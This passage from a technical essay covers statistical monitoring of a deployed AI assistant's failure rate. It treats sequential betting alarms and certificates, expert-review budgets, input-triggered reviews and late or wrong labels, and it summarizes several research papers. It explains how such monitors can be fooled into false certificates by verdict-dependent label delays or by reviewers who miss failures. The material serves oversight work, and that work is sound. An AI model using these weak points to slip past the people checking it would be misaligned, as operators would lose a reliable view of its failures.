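At 500 labels a week, a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of only two weeks between false alarms. Raising it to 260,000 guarantees an average of ten years and less than doubles the number of labels needed to detect a rise. The size of the rise affects that number much more, because h is roughly proportional to the square of the failure rate's distance from the limit when that distance is small.

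### Waiting for the labels

If experts review a constant 5% of conversations, chosen at random, they need about 11,500 conversations to collect 573 labels. The operator could instead review fewer conversations while the assistant is performing well and use the saved reviews when something looks wrong.

Cao analyses a rule of this kind, adapted from a 2013 method called DE-CuSum. In the running example, an expert reads one conversation. If it is good, the experts skip the next 111. If it is a failure, they read every conversation until the good ones outweigh the failures, which takes 39 good ones after a single failure. At the usual failure rate, each cycle uses 5.8 labels on average, so the rule stays within the 5% budget. At a 6% failure rate, each cycle has about a 5% chance of starting a full review that never stops. It takes about 19 cycles for such a review to start, during which the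 experts skip about 2,100 conversations.

| Review rule | Conversations until the alarm | Failures in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation, all the time | about 570 | 34 |
| 5%, then every conversation from the first label after the update | about 600 | 36 |
| One conversation at a time, with breaks | about 2,700 | 160 |
| 5% at random, all the time | about 11,500 | 690 |

The second row is a best case. It adds a wait of about 20 conversations for the next label and assumes that this label gives enough warning to switch on full review. But even at a 6% failure rate, 94% of labels record no failure, so the next label usually wouldn't give any warning.

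The faster rules also need experts who can handle a surge in reviews. The assistant receives 600 conversations in about ten hours, and the experts would have to read more than 570 in that time instead of the usual 30. If they can read at most 500 a week, the alarm takes more than a week under any of these rules.

### A lower limit on the delay

Cao proved how much of the wait is unavoidable for rules that choose when to request a label using only their earlier requests and labels. The result depends on three quantities:

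- A is the false-alarm scale. The chance of a false alarm within the first m cases must be at most m/A.
- h is the evidence per label, as defined above.
- b is the review budget, the expected share of cases reviewed while the system is safe. It doesn't limit reviews after a harmful change.

The delay is the average number of cases from the change to the alarm when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the worst possible history. Cao considers budgets that shrink in proportion to 1/ln A, at which neither cost becomes negligible as A grows. Every such rule then has a worst-case delay of at least

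(ln A)/h + 1/b

to first order, meaning that the corrections are small by comparison when A is very large.

The term 1/b comes from the wait for the first label after the change. The rule cannot respond to the change until that label arrives, so until then it requests labels as it would for a safe system. It makes about bK requests in K cases, so the gaps between requests average about 1/b cases. An adaptive rule can shorten some gaps only by lengthening others. If the change comes right after a request, the operator waits through the whole gap, which is 99 cases with one review every 100 cases.

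The other term comes from comparing the changed system with a hypothetical safe one whose failure rate is exactly θ and whose cases otherwise resemble the changed system's as closely as possible. A rule that quickly raises an alarm for the changed system but rarely for the safe one needs about ln A of evidence to tell them apart, and each case provides at most h on average. The two terms add because, in the proof, the systems can look identical until the first label arrives, so the wait for that label provides no evidence.

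In the running example, the formula gives 573 + 20 = 593 conversations. The 20 comes from waiting and is only 3% of the total. The two terms would be equal at a budget of 0.17%, or about 17 reviews a week. But 593 is only a rough guide, because one of the corrections, 3 ln(ln A)/h, is about 480 conversations at this scale.

It is not known whether any label-only rule can match the formula. In Cao's simulation, the fastest of 12 such rules exceeded full review's delay by 33 to 39 times 1/b. The rule with breaks, shown in the table above, exceeds full review's delay by more than 100 times 1/b. For an operator, the shortcomings of practical rules therefore matter more than the unavoidable wait.

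### Why an average time to a false alarm is not enough

The theorem would be false if it required only that the average time to a false alarm be A. Cao shows this with an absurd monitor, using a budget of 0.1% and an A of 1,000. The operator makes a random draw before launch. With probability 99.9%, the monitor raises an alarm at the first conversation and never requests a label. With probability 0.1%, experts read every conversation and the alarm threshold is 1,000,000.

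The expected share of reviews is 0.1% and the average time to a false alarm is at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 conversations, so the monitor meets both requirements. Its delay after a rise to 6% is about 1,150 conversations, shorter than the 573 + 1,000 = 1,573 that the formula would give. Yet the monitor raises a false alarm immediately in 999 of 1,000 deployments.

If the monitor gets past the first conversation, it must be the version that reads everything, so the 0.1% budget no longer restricts it. Limiting the chance of an *early* false alarm rules out this trick, and Cao proves that both kinds of e-detector above have such a limit. The limit can be quite loose, since the wait of 1/b remains even if the permitted chance of a false alarm over an initial period is 1/(ln A)³.

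### Letting the inputs trigger reviews

The operator sees every conversation as it arrives, so a change in what users ask could trigger more reviews before any label shows a problem. But such a change can't justify an alarm by itself, because similar changes in inputs can come with lower or higher error rates. Cao gives the example of a model that predicts people's incomes, trained on census data from California. The inputs from South Dakota and Washington, DC differ from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate is 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota.

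Cao's input-triggered rule divides the stream into blocks and compares the average input in each block with a reference from a safe period. If a block looks unusual, experts review every case in the next block. The operator sets the cutoff for "unusual" so that at most a share b of safe blocks trigger a review.

For the assistant, a block could be 200 conversations, of which about 20 are normally hard. If 28 or more hard conversations triggered a review, about 4% of safe blocks would trigger one. If the share of hard conversations doubled, 99% of blocks would trigger a review.

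Only reviewed conversations change the wealth. Before seeing a block, the operator decides whether to review it, so the choice is predictable. The game therefore stays fair however the inputs change, as long as the failure rate stays at or below the limit. No weights are necessary because the experts read every conversation in a reviewed block.

For inputs that follow a bell curve and shift by a fixed amount, Cao proved that this rule's worst-case delay is (ln A)/h to first order, without the 1/b. If the inputs don't change, as when the assistant starts quoting last year's prices, the trigger can't help, and the lower limit with 1/b applies to every rule, even one that uses the inputs.

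A *hybrid* rule covers both situations by giving half the budget to the input trigger and half to a label-only rule. Experts review a case if either one selects it, and all the labels go into the same e-detector.

### The census experiments

Cao tested these rules on two models trained on Californian census data, one predicting income and the other travel time. After 5,000 cases from California, the stream switched to another state. The false-alarm scale was one million. Cao ran each setting 500 times, and each run ended 200,000 cases after the switch.

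The table shows the travel-time model with a budget of 0.2%. Its error rate in Nebraska was 43.7%, above the limit of 34.4%. In the last column, the inputs still came from California, but Cao randomly swapped right and wrong predictions until the error rate reached 39.4%. The averages count a missed rise as 200,000 cases.

| Review rule | Average delay, Nebraska | Average delay, inputs unchanged |
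|---|---|---|
| Every case | 803 | 2,700 |
| Input trigger | 858 | 200,000 (missed in all 500 runs) |
| Hybrid | 859 | 70,236 (missed in 49) |
| Best of three label-only rules | 16,682 | 38,346 |
| 0.2% at random | 193,592 (missed in 446) | 200,000 (missed in all 500) |

Across both models, three budgets and six states where errors rose, the best of the three label-only rules took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input trigger to detect the rise. The gap widened as the budget shrank, as the theory predicts. The comparison favored the label-only rules, because Cao tuned them with the exact error rate in California and picked the fastest of the three afterwards.

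When the inputs didn't change, the input trigger did badly at every budget. Even with a 1% budget, it missed the rise in 153 of 500 runs with the income model and 411 of 500 with the travel-time model. The hybrid did about as well as the input trigger when the inputs changed. When they didn't, it took roughly twice as long to detect the rise as a label-only rule with the full budget, which is a reasonable delay for a rule that detects both kinds of change.

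A harmless change can lead to far too many label requests, though. After the switch to Washington, DC, where the income model did better than in California, the input trigger selected about 99.8% of inputs for labeling. That was nearly 200,000 labels, when the budget of 0.2% allowed for 400. The budget applies only to inputs like those from the safe period, so it doesn't limit reviews while the new inputs keep looking unusual. For the assistant, a harmless change in users' questions could send all 10,000 conversations a week to experts who can read only 500.

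Cao's remedy is to use the new inputs as the reference once the labels provide enough evidence that the error rate is below the limit. This reduced the reviews in DC to about 2% over the whole period and to between 0.15% and 0.7% in the second half, depending on the budget. It didn't delay the alarm in the tested states where errors rose. Cao tried this version only with the income model.

One label-only rule for the income model also missed small rises because of how it rounded its score. The rounding favored a return to skipping whenever the error rate was below 21.9%, although the limit was 20.1%. When the error rate rose to 21% and the inputs stayed the same, the rule missed the rise in 472 of 500 runs, even with a million cases after the change. A version with different rounding and no cap on its score detected the rise in every run, after about 103,500 cases on average. Operators should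 therefore test a review rule on rises just above the limit as well as on large ones.

The experiments are good evidence that the trigger works when harm comes with a visible change in the inputs, but weaker evidence about rare failures, because both models were wrong far more often than the assistant in the running example.

### MLDemon and Drift2Act

Two earlier systems also use unlabeled data to decide when to request labels, but their guarantees are different. One of them, *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022), combines the inputs with a few expert labels to keep a running estimate of a model's performance. It requests more labels, within a budget, when the model needs checking. In tests on data that changed over time, it did better than existing methods.

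Ginart and colleagues analyzed the combined cost of labels and mistakes, where a mistake is an inaccurate estimate or a wrong decision about whether performance has crossed a threshold. They proved that, for a broad class of gradual changes, no method's worst-case cost can shrink at a faster rate than their method's. This result helps an operator who wants a good estimate at a reasonable price, but it doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm or the worst-case delay in detecting a rise in failures.

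*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift2Act, a system that also decides how to respond to a problem. It tracks changes in the inputs, in the model's uncertainty and in how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It uses these to estimate what kind of change is happening and how many labels to request. It then draws a uniform random sample from a recent window of cases and computes an upper bound on the window's average loss. If the bound is at or below the limit, the model keeps running, perhaps with a lightweight correction. Otherwise, the system hands cases to humans and schedules retraining or a return to an older version.

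With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the bound is correct for every window, so the model never runs without the fallback while the window's average loss is above the limit. This guarantee is closer to a repeated certificate of safety than to an alarm. Cao points out that a bound based on too few labels can trigger the fallback even when the model is safe.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act on medical images from several hospitals, with an error limit of 20%. Drift2Act had no steps with a risk above the limit, compared with 7 for the same system without the bound and 46 for a monitor that only raised alarms. Detection took 20, 19 and 22 steps, respectively, but the risk fell back below the limit after 62, 98 and 210 steps. The benefit therefore came from the response rather than from faster detection.

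The reported costs are hard to reconcile with the published formula. At 0.05 units per label, the total cost of 24.6 units would cover at most 492 labels in the whole test. To show that the error rate is below 20%, the formula requires about 180 labels in the first window if none of them shows an error, about 880 if one in ten does, and more in later windows.

Drift2Act's bound is far too wide for rare failures because it doesn't account for how little the losses vary. With δ at 5%, the first window would need about 12,700 failure-free labels to certify a failure rate below a 3% limit. A betting certificate would need 115 for the same share of the error allowance, so an operator could keep Drift2Act's responses and replace its bound with a betting certificate.

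## Labels that arrive late

In all the calculations so far, the expert's verdict arrived as soon as the operator asked for it. In practice, a review can take days, and a bank may wait weeks for customers to report fraud. Late labels slow every monitor and can also make its conclusions wrong, depending on why the labels are late.

### When the delay depends on the verdict

Suppose the experts review 100 randomly chosen conversations each working day and the assistant fails in exactly three of them, so an alarm with a 3% limit should stay silent. The experts confirm the three failures within a day, because one clear mistake is enough. The other 97 conversations take ten working days, because an expert has to check every statement before passing one. The labels returned on the first two days are therefore all failures.

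If the operator enters the labels into the alarm game in the order they come back and keeps the earlier bet of 1.03, each failure doubles the wealth. The fifth failure brings it to 32, which triggers a false alarm on the second day. The good labels that would have kept the wealth down arrive more than a week later. Even an assistant that fails 1% of the time would probably trigger a false alarm before the first good label came back.

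The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the experts pass good answers the same day but send suspected failures to a committee that takes ten days. For the first ten days, the operator receives 97 good labels a day and no failures. In the certificate game with a bet of 0.313, 321 good labels in a row bring the wealth to 20, so the operator issues a false certificate on the fourth day. An assistant that fails 30% of the time would get its certificate on the fifth day.

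*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) distinguishes between delays that depend on the reward and delays that don't, in systems that learn from rewards. If the delay depends on the reward, the observed average is biased toward outcomes that arrive sooner. One of the paper's examples is clinical trials, where some side effects take longer than others to appear.

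If the delays are unrelated to the verdicts, monitoring stays valid whatever order the labels return in, because the next label is as likely to be a failure as any other. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which covers systems that look up documents before answering, proves this for independent cases. The operator must fix the bet before each batch of labels arrives, and the whole schedule of delays must be independent of all the verdicts, since otherwise one label's delay could reveal the verdict on another case.

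That condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose the experts label easy conversations the same day and hard ones after ten days. Within each group, the delay doesn't depend on the verdict. But for the first ten days, all the returned labels come from easy conversations, which almost never fail. An assistant with an overall failure rate of 3% would usually get a false certificate on the fourth day.

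### Waiting and keeping the original order

The simplest valid method is to wait for a whole *cohort*, such as all the conversations selected for review on one day. Once every label in the cohort is back, the operator enters them in the order the conversations arrived. The cohorts also have to be entered in date order. If the operator entered whichever cohort was complete first, cohorts with many quick verdicts would go in early and bring back the bias. In the first example, waiting delays every conclusion by ten working days, and the failures that the experts confirm on the first day go unused for nine more.

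The operator can also process cases one at a time in order of arrival, pausing whenever a label is missing until it arrives. The wealth after n cases is then the same as it would have been without delays, though the operator sees it later. Ville's inequality covers every n at once, so its bound holds no matter when each value becomes visible, even if the timing depends on the verdicts.

The drawback is that one slow label delays the use of all the labels after it. Suppose 99% of labels return within a day and 1% take 60 days. With 100 reviews a day, about one label a day is slow, so a case from almost 60 days ago is nearly always still waiting for its label, and the newest usable evidence is almost 60 days old.

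Some labels never arrive. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) considers a system that receives data only on purchases. Until someone buys, the data are the same whether nobody will ever buy or everybody will buy much later. An operator who learns of failures only through complaints has the same problem with every user who has not complained. One remedy is to set a deadline, for example by defining the loss as 1 if a user reports a failure within 30 days and 0 otherwise. Every label is then final after 30 days, but the resulting rate leaves out failures that users report later or never.

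### Filling in the least favorable verdict

The operator can use the labels that have returned without waiting for the rest by giving every pending case the value least favorable to the claim. To raise an alarm, the operator counts pending cases as good, and to issue a certificate, counts them as failures. *Merit-based Fair Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Unrestricted Feedback Delays* (2024) uses optimistic and pessimistic values similarly in a learning algorithm for rewards whose delay depends on their size.

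The proof compares two products. With immediate labels, case t would multiply the alarm's wealth by 1 + λₜ(Lₜ − θ). While the case is pending, the operator uses 1 − λₜθ. Since the loss is never below 0,

0 ≤ 1 − λₜθ ≤ 1 + λₜ(Lₜ − θ).

Multiplying such inequalities for nonnegative numbers preserves their order, so the filled-in wealth after n cases is never higher than the true wealth after n cases. If the filled-in wealth reaches 20, the true wealth has reached 20 as well, so the 5% limit on false alarms still holds. For a certificate the corresponding inequality is

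0 ≤ 1 + λₜ(θ − 1) ≤ 1 + λₜ(θ − Lₜ).

The proof makes no assumption about why labels are late, but it requires both products to use the same bets, fixed in advance. The operator may base the bet for a case on labels that returned before the case came in, but can't change it later. In the first example, anyone who sees a case still open after two days knows the answer was good, so a bet chosen then would be on a known result.

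Because failures are rare, filling in pending labels weakens alarms only slightly but weakens certificates severely. If the assistant fails 6% of the time, the alarm's wealth can still grow as long as confirmed failures make up more than 3% of all reviewed cases, so almost half of the failures may be pending. At the usual failure rate of 2.09%, a certificate has room for only 0.91% of cases to be good but pending, since each of these counts as a failure. A single pending case reduces the alarm's wealth by about 3% and the certificate's by 30%.

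If good answers take ten days, about 979 of them are pending at any time. The operator would have to review 107,600 conversations, over more than four years, before the filled-in failure rate fell below 3%. But the operator can leave out the newest cases, because the proof holds for every number of cases n at once. The operator can therefore compute the filled-in wealth at each n and use the highest value. This is never slower than processing the cases in order.

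The table gives average times from launch, in working days, assuming 100 reviews a day, a 3% limit and the best fixed bets. The alarm column assumes a failure rate of 6%, and the certificate column assumes 2.09%.

| Delays | Treatment | Alarm | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none needed | 3 days | 19 days |
| Failures 1 day, good answers 10 days | wait for cohorts | 13 days | 29 days |
| Failures 1 day, good answers 10 days | fill in, using the best n | 4 days | 29 days |
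| Failures 10 days, good answers 1 day | wait for cohorts | 13 days | 29 days |
| Failures 10 days, good answers 1 day | fill in, using the best n | 13 days | 20 days |

Filling in the pending cases helps most when the guess about them is right. In the last row, nearly every case still open after a day is a failure, so the certificate is delayed by only a day.

Filling in pending labels as good reduces an alarm's wealth more when the alarm uses an automatic judge. If the judge gives a pending conversation a 20% chance of failure and the review probability is 5%, counting it as good gives a corrected loss of 0.2 − 0.2/0.05 = −3.8. At a bet of 0.1, that one case reduces the wealth by 38%. An operator with many late labels may therefore be better off running the alarm without a judge.

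### Delayed audits and review queues

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* builds the same idea into confidence intervals. It compares versions of a service, such as several chatbots, using a judge's scores and selective human audits. After N cases with P audits pending and a smallest review probability of q, it widens the interval on each side by

P/(qN).

This covers the worst case in both directions, because a pending audit can change the sum by at most 1/q. The interval is valid even if the delay depends on the verdict.

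With uniform review, qN is the expected number of audits requested, so the extra width is the share of those audits still pending. In the running example, if every label takes two weeks, that share is 50% after four weeks and 3.8% after a year. An extra 3.8 percentage points is too much for a 3% limit, but it matters less when comparing chatbots that succeed 50 to 70% of the time.

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, also bounds how much delays can postpone a decision. The bound assumes that the delay is independent of the verdict, given everything known at the time of the request. Under this bound, if no delay exceeds D rounds, the procedure stops at most D rounds later than it would without delays. The proof doesn't seem to account for newer audits that may be pending by then and widen the interval again. The bound does hold if the operator can go back and check the older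 cases alone. The November version instead proves that the procedure eventually stops if delays have a fixed maximum.

The March version of *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* tested the method with 20 trials for each of three delay distributions, allowing a 10% chance of error:

| Delay in rounds | Median extra rounds | 95th percentile of extra rounds | Trials with correct intervals throughout |
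|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10, all equally likely | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Geometric, about 2.3 on average | 1 | 4 | 95% |
| Heavy-tailed, at most 50 | 3 | 12 | 95% |

This test was easy because one of the two models compared was right 100% of the time and the other about 7%, and the delays were short compared with the 90 to 180 rounds that a decision took on average. The simulated delays also didn't depend on the verdict, so the results are little evidence about the harder case where they do.

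The November version adds a simulation in which reviewing a failure takes five units of time and reviewing a success takes one. Requests wait in a queue, and the procedure processes cases in order of arrival. It searches four configurations for one whose success rate is within five percentage points of the best. The table shows how many of 200 runs reached a decision within 20,000 cases.

| New cases per unit of time | Auditors | 40% audited | 70% audited | All audited |
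|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 183 | 199 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 183 | 200 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 165 | 16 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 183 | 200 | 169 |

Every decision reached was correct, but requesting more audits often prevented a decision from being reached. With one auditor and the faster stream, auditing everything left an average of 13,005 requests unanswered at the end. A backlog would also build up if an operator requested 600 reviews a week from experts who can do 500. After 20 weeks it would hold 2,000 conversations, and each new request would wait four weeks.

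### Counting by the calendar

*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) studies a related problem in online experiments, where a company randomly gives each customer one of two versions of a product. The version can change whether a customer buys, how much they spend and when. One customer in the paper's example data would spend 0.69 at time 1.48 with the new version, or 1.20 at time 19.49 with the old one. The new version therefore looks better for this customer at time 5 but worse at time 20.

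Because the version a customer receives affects which outcomes come first, Lindon and Kallus index their confidence sequences by calendar time instead of by case. For each date, they estimate the revenue that would have come in so far if every customer who had entered by then had received a given version. A purchase that hasn't happened yet counts as zero, which is correct because it has brought in no revenue by that date. They treat each customer's possible purchases as fixed and only the assignment to versions as random, so they don't need to assume that customers or market conditions stay the same.

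The corresponding quantity for the assistant is the number of failures confirmed so far. If confirming a failure takes ten working days, then 15 days after launch the experts have confirmed failures only from the first five days. The confirmed rate is about 0.7%, but the true rate is 2.09%. Because later confirmations can only add failures, the confirmed rate can justify an alarm but not a certificate.

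Comparing two versions is harder than measuring one. Whether an estimate's error behaves like a fair game depends on when we treat the random assignment as revealed. If we reveal it when the customer enters, we can predict the later jump in the error. Waiting until the customer buys can be too late, because the error may already have changed. For the customer above, the error in the new version's estimate changes at time 1.48 even if they received the old version, but in that case their purchase would reveal the assignment only at 19.49.

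For one version, the error is a martingale if we reveal the assignment when the customer buys, or would have bought, with that version. This moment differs between the two versions, and Lindon and Kallus prove that no order of revealing information makes the error in the difference a martingale. They therefore compute a separate confidence sequence for each version and split the error allowance between the two sequences. This sometimes gives a narrower interval than the traditional way of bounding the variance of the difference, particularly when one version's outcomes arrive much sooner.

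Predictions are hard to use in this setting. To keep the game fair, a correction based on a customer's predicted spending would have to start exactly when that customer buys or would have bought. The company can't observe that moment for customers who received the other version, so the practical method uses inverse-probability weights alone. The method's confidence sequences are asymptotic, so they suit very rare failures poorly.

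### Before any label returns

While they wait for labels, operators often watch *proxy signals* such as changes in the inputs, the model's stated confidence or disagreement between models. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested a combination of such signals on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes in the data and simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The signals detected every change that affected the inputs, whether or not the link between inputs and fraud also changed, but they never detected a change in that link alone.

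An assistant that starts quoting last year's prices could go undetected by these signals for the same reason. Fraudsters exploit this by changing their methods while keeping their transactions similar to legitimate ones.

Some tools estimate a model's accuracy from the probabilities it outputs. Solozobov notes that such estimates depend on the model staying well calibrated and typically become too optimistic when the link between inputs and outcomes changes. These estimates therefore have the same weakness as imputation with an outdated judge.

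Proxy signals can still guide reviews and bets without weakening the guarantee, because the operator chooses both before the labels arrive. If complaints rise, the operator can send more of the next conversations for review and raise the alarm's bet on them. If the complaints are unrelated to failures, the operator only wastes some reviews and loses some wealth.

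## Wrong labels and other broken assumptions

Unlike late labels, which are usually still correct, wrong labels cause a problem that the betting game can't detect. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false statement about the failures that reviewers record, which may differ from the failures that occur. Gao and colleagues assume that the human labels are correct, as does *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), which labels cells automatically and sends some of them to experts.

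### Missed failures and false failures

Let r be the true failure rate. The reviewers' *sensitivity* s is the share of failures that they record as failures, and their *false-positive rate* f is the share of good answers that they record as failures. The recorded failure rate is

r × s + (1 − r) × f.

Suppose the assistant fails 4% of the time, and reviewers miss 30% of the failures but never reject a good answer. The recorded rate is 2.8%, so the operator is certain to eventually issue a false certificate for the 3% limit. This takes about 42,600 labels on average, or 85 weeks. If the true rate is 3.5%, the recorded rate is 2.45% and the false certificate takes 11 weeks.

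False positives distort the recorded failure rate most when failures are rare. If the true rate is 0.5% and reviewers reject 1% of good answers, the recorded rate is 1.5%, and two out of three recorded failures are good answers. An alarm with a 1% limit would go off after about 2,800 labels, although the assistant is well within the limit. In the running example, the same 1% error rate raises the recorded rate from 2.09% to 3.07%, so the operator would probably never get the certificate.

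Miss rates of 30% are realistic for rare targets, at least in visual search, where researchers have studied them most. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, although they could tell targets from other items about as well as before. In some earlier studies they cite, the miss rate rose from 10% to 30–40%. The effect was not significantly smaller in professionals than in novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect is probably somewhat overestimated. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists.

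Reading chatbot answers is a different task, but reviewers of an assistant that fails 2% of the time also rarely see a failure. Reviewers who caught 90% of the failures in a training set that was half failures may catch a much smaller share in ordinary traffic.

### Correcting for a known sensitivity

The correction for missed failures is simple. Since (1 − r) × f can't be negative, the recorded rate is at least r × s. If the operator knows that the sensitivity is at least s₀, then

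true rate ≤ recorded rate / s₀.

The operator can therefore certify a true rate below θ by running the usual test with the stricter limit s₀θ. If the sensitivity is at least s₀ = 70%, the 3% limit becomes 2.1%. False positives can delay this certificate but can't make it false.

The penalty depends on how close the bound is to the true value. The table assumes a bound of 70%, no false positives and the usual failure rate of 2.09%.

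| Actual sensitivity | Recorded failure rate | Average number of labels for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.46% | 2,720 |
| 90% | 1.88% | 24,800 |
| 100% | 2.09% | over 12 million |

If the reviewers are perfect, the operator has practically no chance of getting the certificate here, because the reviewers find every failure and the operator still assumes that they may have missed 30%. A good estimate of the reviewers' sensitivity is therefore worth some effort.

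An alarm needs an upper bound on the false-positive rate instead. If that rate is at most f₀, the operator raises the limit on the recorded rate from θ to θ + (1 − θ)f₀, which is 3.97% when θ is 3% and f₀ is 1%. If both rates are known exactly, solving the first formula for r gives (recorded rate − f)/(s − f). *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) cites Levy and Kass (1970) for the corresponding correction in medical testing.

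The operator can measure the reviewers' sensitivity by planting known failures among the cases they read. If they catch 85 of 100, an exact 97.5% lower bound on their sensitivity is 76.5%. The operator then splits the 5% error allowance equally between this bound and the certificate, so the recorded limit is 2.29% and the wealth must reach 40. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) treats the related problem of a medical test whose two error rates come from small samples.

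Airport security already uses a system that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tracks how many each screener finds, as described in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own experiment, students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback to 250 real trials helped the students find more of the real targets.

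The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. The measurement also depends on this, because the estimated sensitivity is too high if planted failures are easier to spot than real ones. An operator also has to keep planting failures, since reviewers may become less careful once the planting stops. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that the volume and speed of AI output push human reviewers toward rubber-stamping.

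Showing reviewers an automatic judge's verdict is also risky. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Reviewers should probably give their own verdict before seeing the judge's.

### Sending some reviewed cases to a stronger panel

The operator can also avoid assuming anything about the reviewers' sensitivity by having a stronger panel re-read some of the conversations they review. The first reviewers read each conversation with probability q, and the panel re-reads each reviewed conversation with probability p, which may depend on the first verdict. The panel therefore reads a conversation with probability qp, so each failure it confirms counts as 1/(qp) failures.

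The proof applies the earlier argument twice. Let A be the panel's loss for the conversation. Averaged over the panel's draw, the weighted loss is p × A/p = A, and averaging that over the first draw gives A again. This holds even if the first reviewers are biased, careless or all wrong in the same way.

If the assistant fails 4% of the time and reviewers miss 30% of the failures, then 500 reviewed conversations a week contain 20 failures, of which the reviewers record 14. The panel re-reads all 14 and a random 10% of the conversations that passed, where it finds 0.6 of the six missed failures on average. Each recorded failure counts as 20 failures, because reviewers see one in 20 of the week's 10,000 conversations. Each missed failure the panel finds counts as 200 failures, because the panel re-reads only a tenth of the conversations that passed. The weighted total averages 280 + 120 = 400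 failures, which is the correct 4%.

The next table shows the effect of this at the usual failure rate of 2.09%. The reviewers still miss 30% of failures, the operator uses the best fixed bets, and the panel re-reads every recorded failure in all rows but the first.

| Share of passed conversations that the panel re-reads | Panel's cases per week | Average number of first-stage labels for a certificate |
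|---|---|---|
| None, no panel | 0 | 600 (covers recorded failures only) |
| 10% | 57 | 9,300 |
| 30% | 155 | 3,600 |
| 100% | 500 | 1,890 |

With a re-reading rate of 10%, the certificate takes more than four months, because the bet has to allow for a missed failure that counts ten times as much as a recorded one. Re-reading 30% takes nearly three times as many panel hours per week but shortens the wait to about seven weeks, so the total number of hours is only slightly higher.

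In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) developed a more efficient version. They predict the panel's verdict from the first reviewers' labels and use the cases the panel reviewed to correct the prediction, as prediction-powered inference does for a judge. In simulations where about 43% of cases were positive, their 95% intervals for that share contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. Intervals computed by treating the majority label of two reviewers as correct contained it 43% to 82% of the time.

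Compared with using the panel's verdicts alone, the method reduced the estimate's typical error by 19% with good reviewers, 12% with mediocre ones and hardly at all with poor ones. Its intervals are large-sample approximations for a finished dataset, but the correction also works one case at a time in the betting game, as long as the operator fixes the prediction and both probabilities before the panel gives its verdict.

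Majority voting failed because reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Suppose the assistant quotes last year's prices and neither of two reviewers has read the new price list. Both will accept the outdated prices as correct, so a rule that sends cases to the panel only when reviewers disagree will never catch these errors. Chew and Williams therefore recommend that cases on which the reviewers agree also go to the panel with at least a minimum probability, and that both review probabilities be recorded with the labels.

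The panel can also be wrong, and any bias it has carries over to the result. Some questions may not have a single right answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites research arguing that disagreement about toxicity or hate speech often reflects different views rather than mistakes. In such cases, a certificate is about failures as defined by the panel's rules.

### Do targeted reviews collect worse labels?

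The least-variance rule sends experts to the cases whose outcomes are hardest to predict, which may also be the cases experts mislabel most often. Suppose they mislabel 10% of hard conversations and 1% of easy ones. Then about 9.5 of 500 labels a week are wrong under uniform review, compared with about 31 under the least-variance rule.

This does not make the estimated failure rate more biased. As long as reviewers would give a conversation the same verdict under either plan, the weighted average has the same expected value under both. The extra wrong labels instead harm the judge and the review rule, because the operator uses labels to train both. A worse judge or rule slows monitoring, but it doesn't cause false certificates beyond those that wrong labels already cause.

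Targeting may also help reviewers stay alert and miss fewer failures. Under the least-variance rule, about 12% of the conversations they read are failures, instead of 2%. Luggage screeners are more likely to miss items that are rare, and the same may be true of reviewers.

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tested whether label errors on hard cases cancel out the benefit of choosing uncertain cases to label. The experiment concerns training a model, not monitoring one. A simple classifier started with 20 correct labels and received five more at a time until it had 120. The new labels were for either the cases where its predictions were least certain or random ones. Uy added label errors to up to 30% of cases, either at random or mostly on difficult ones, and repeated each test 100 times on three public datasets covering breast tumors, banknotes and telescope signals.

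With correct labels, choosing uncertain cases raised the average accuracy during training by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On the tumor data, label errors concentrated on difficult cases reduced this advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than random errors did, at six of the eight error rates. The other two datasets showed no such difference. The average advantage did not become a disadvantage in any setting.

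Uy also asked why errors concentrated near the classifier's decision boundary might be worse. The classifier could collect more wrong labels, or each wrong label could do more harm. To separate these explanations, Uy compared concentrated errors with random errors that produced about the same number of wrong labels. The concentrated errors did no detectable extra harm, and on the telescope data they did significantly less harm at two error rates.

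These results give some reassurance about training a judge on targeted labels, but the errors were artificial and the datasets had few rare cases. With correct telescope labels, choosing uncertain cases to label raised average accuracy by 1.1 points. But it also lowered the share of signals the classifier found at a 1% false-positive rate by 3.2 points, which would matter more to an operator looking for rare failures.

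### Auditing the labels themselves

An operator with a large archive of verdicts may want to know how many are wrong. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) answers this kind of question for 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. Landowners can receive payments based on the diversity of species on their land, so wrong labels can make those payments too high or too low. The submitted labels implied a diversity score of 8.16, but the score fell to 4.94 after experts checked them.

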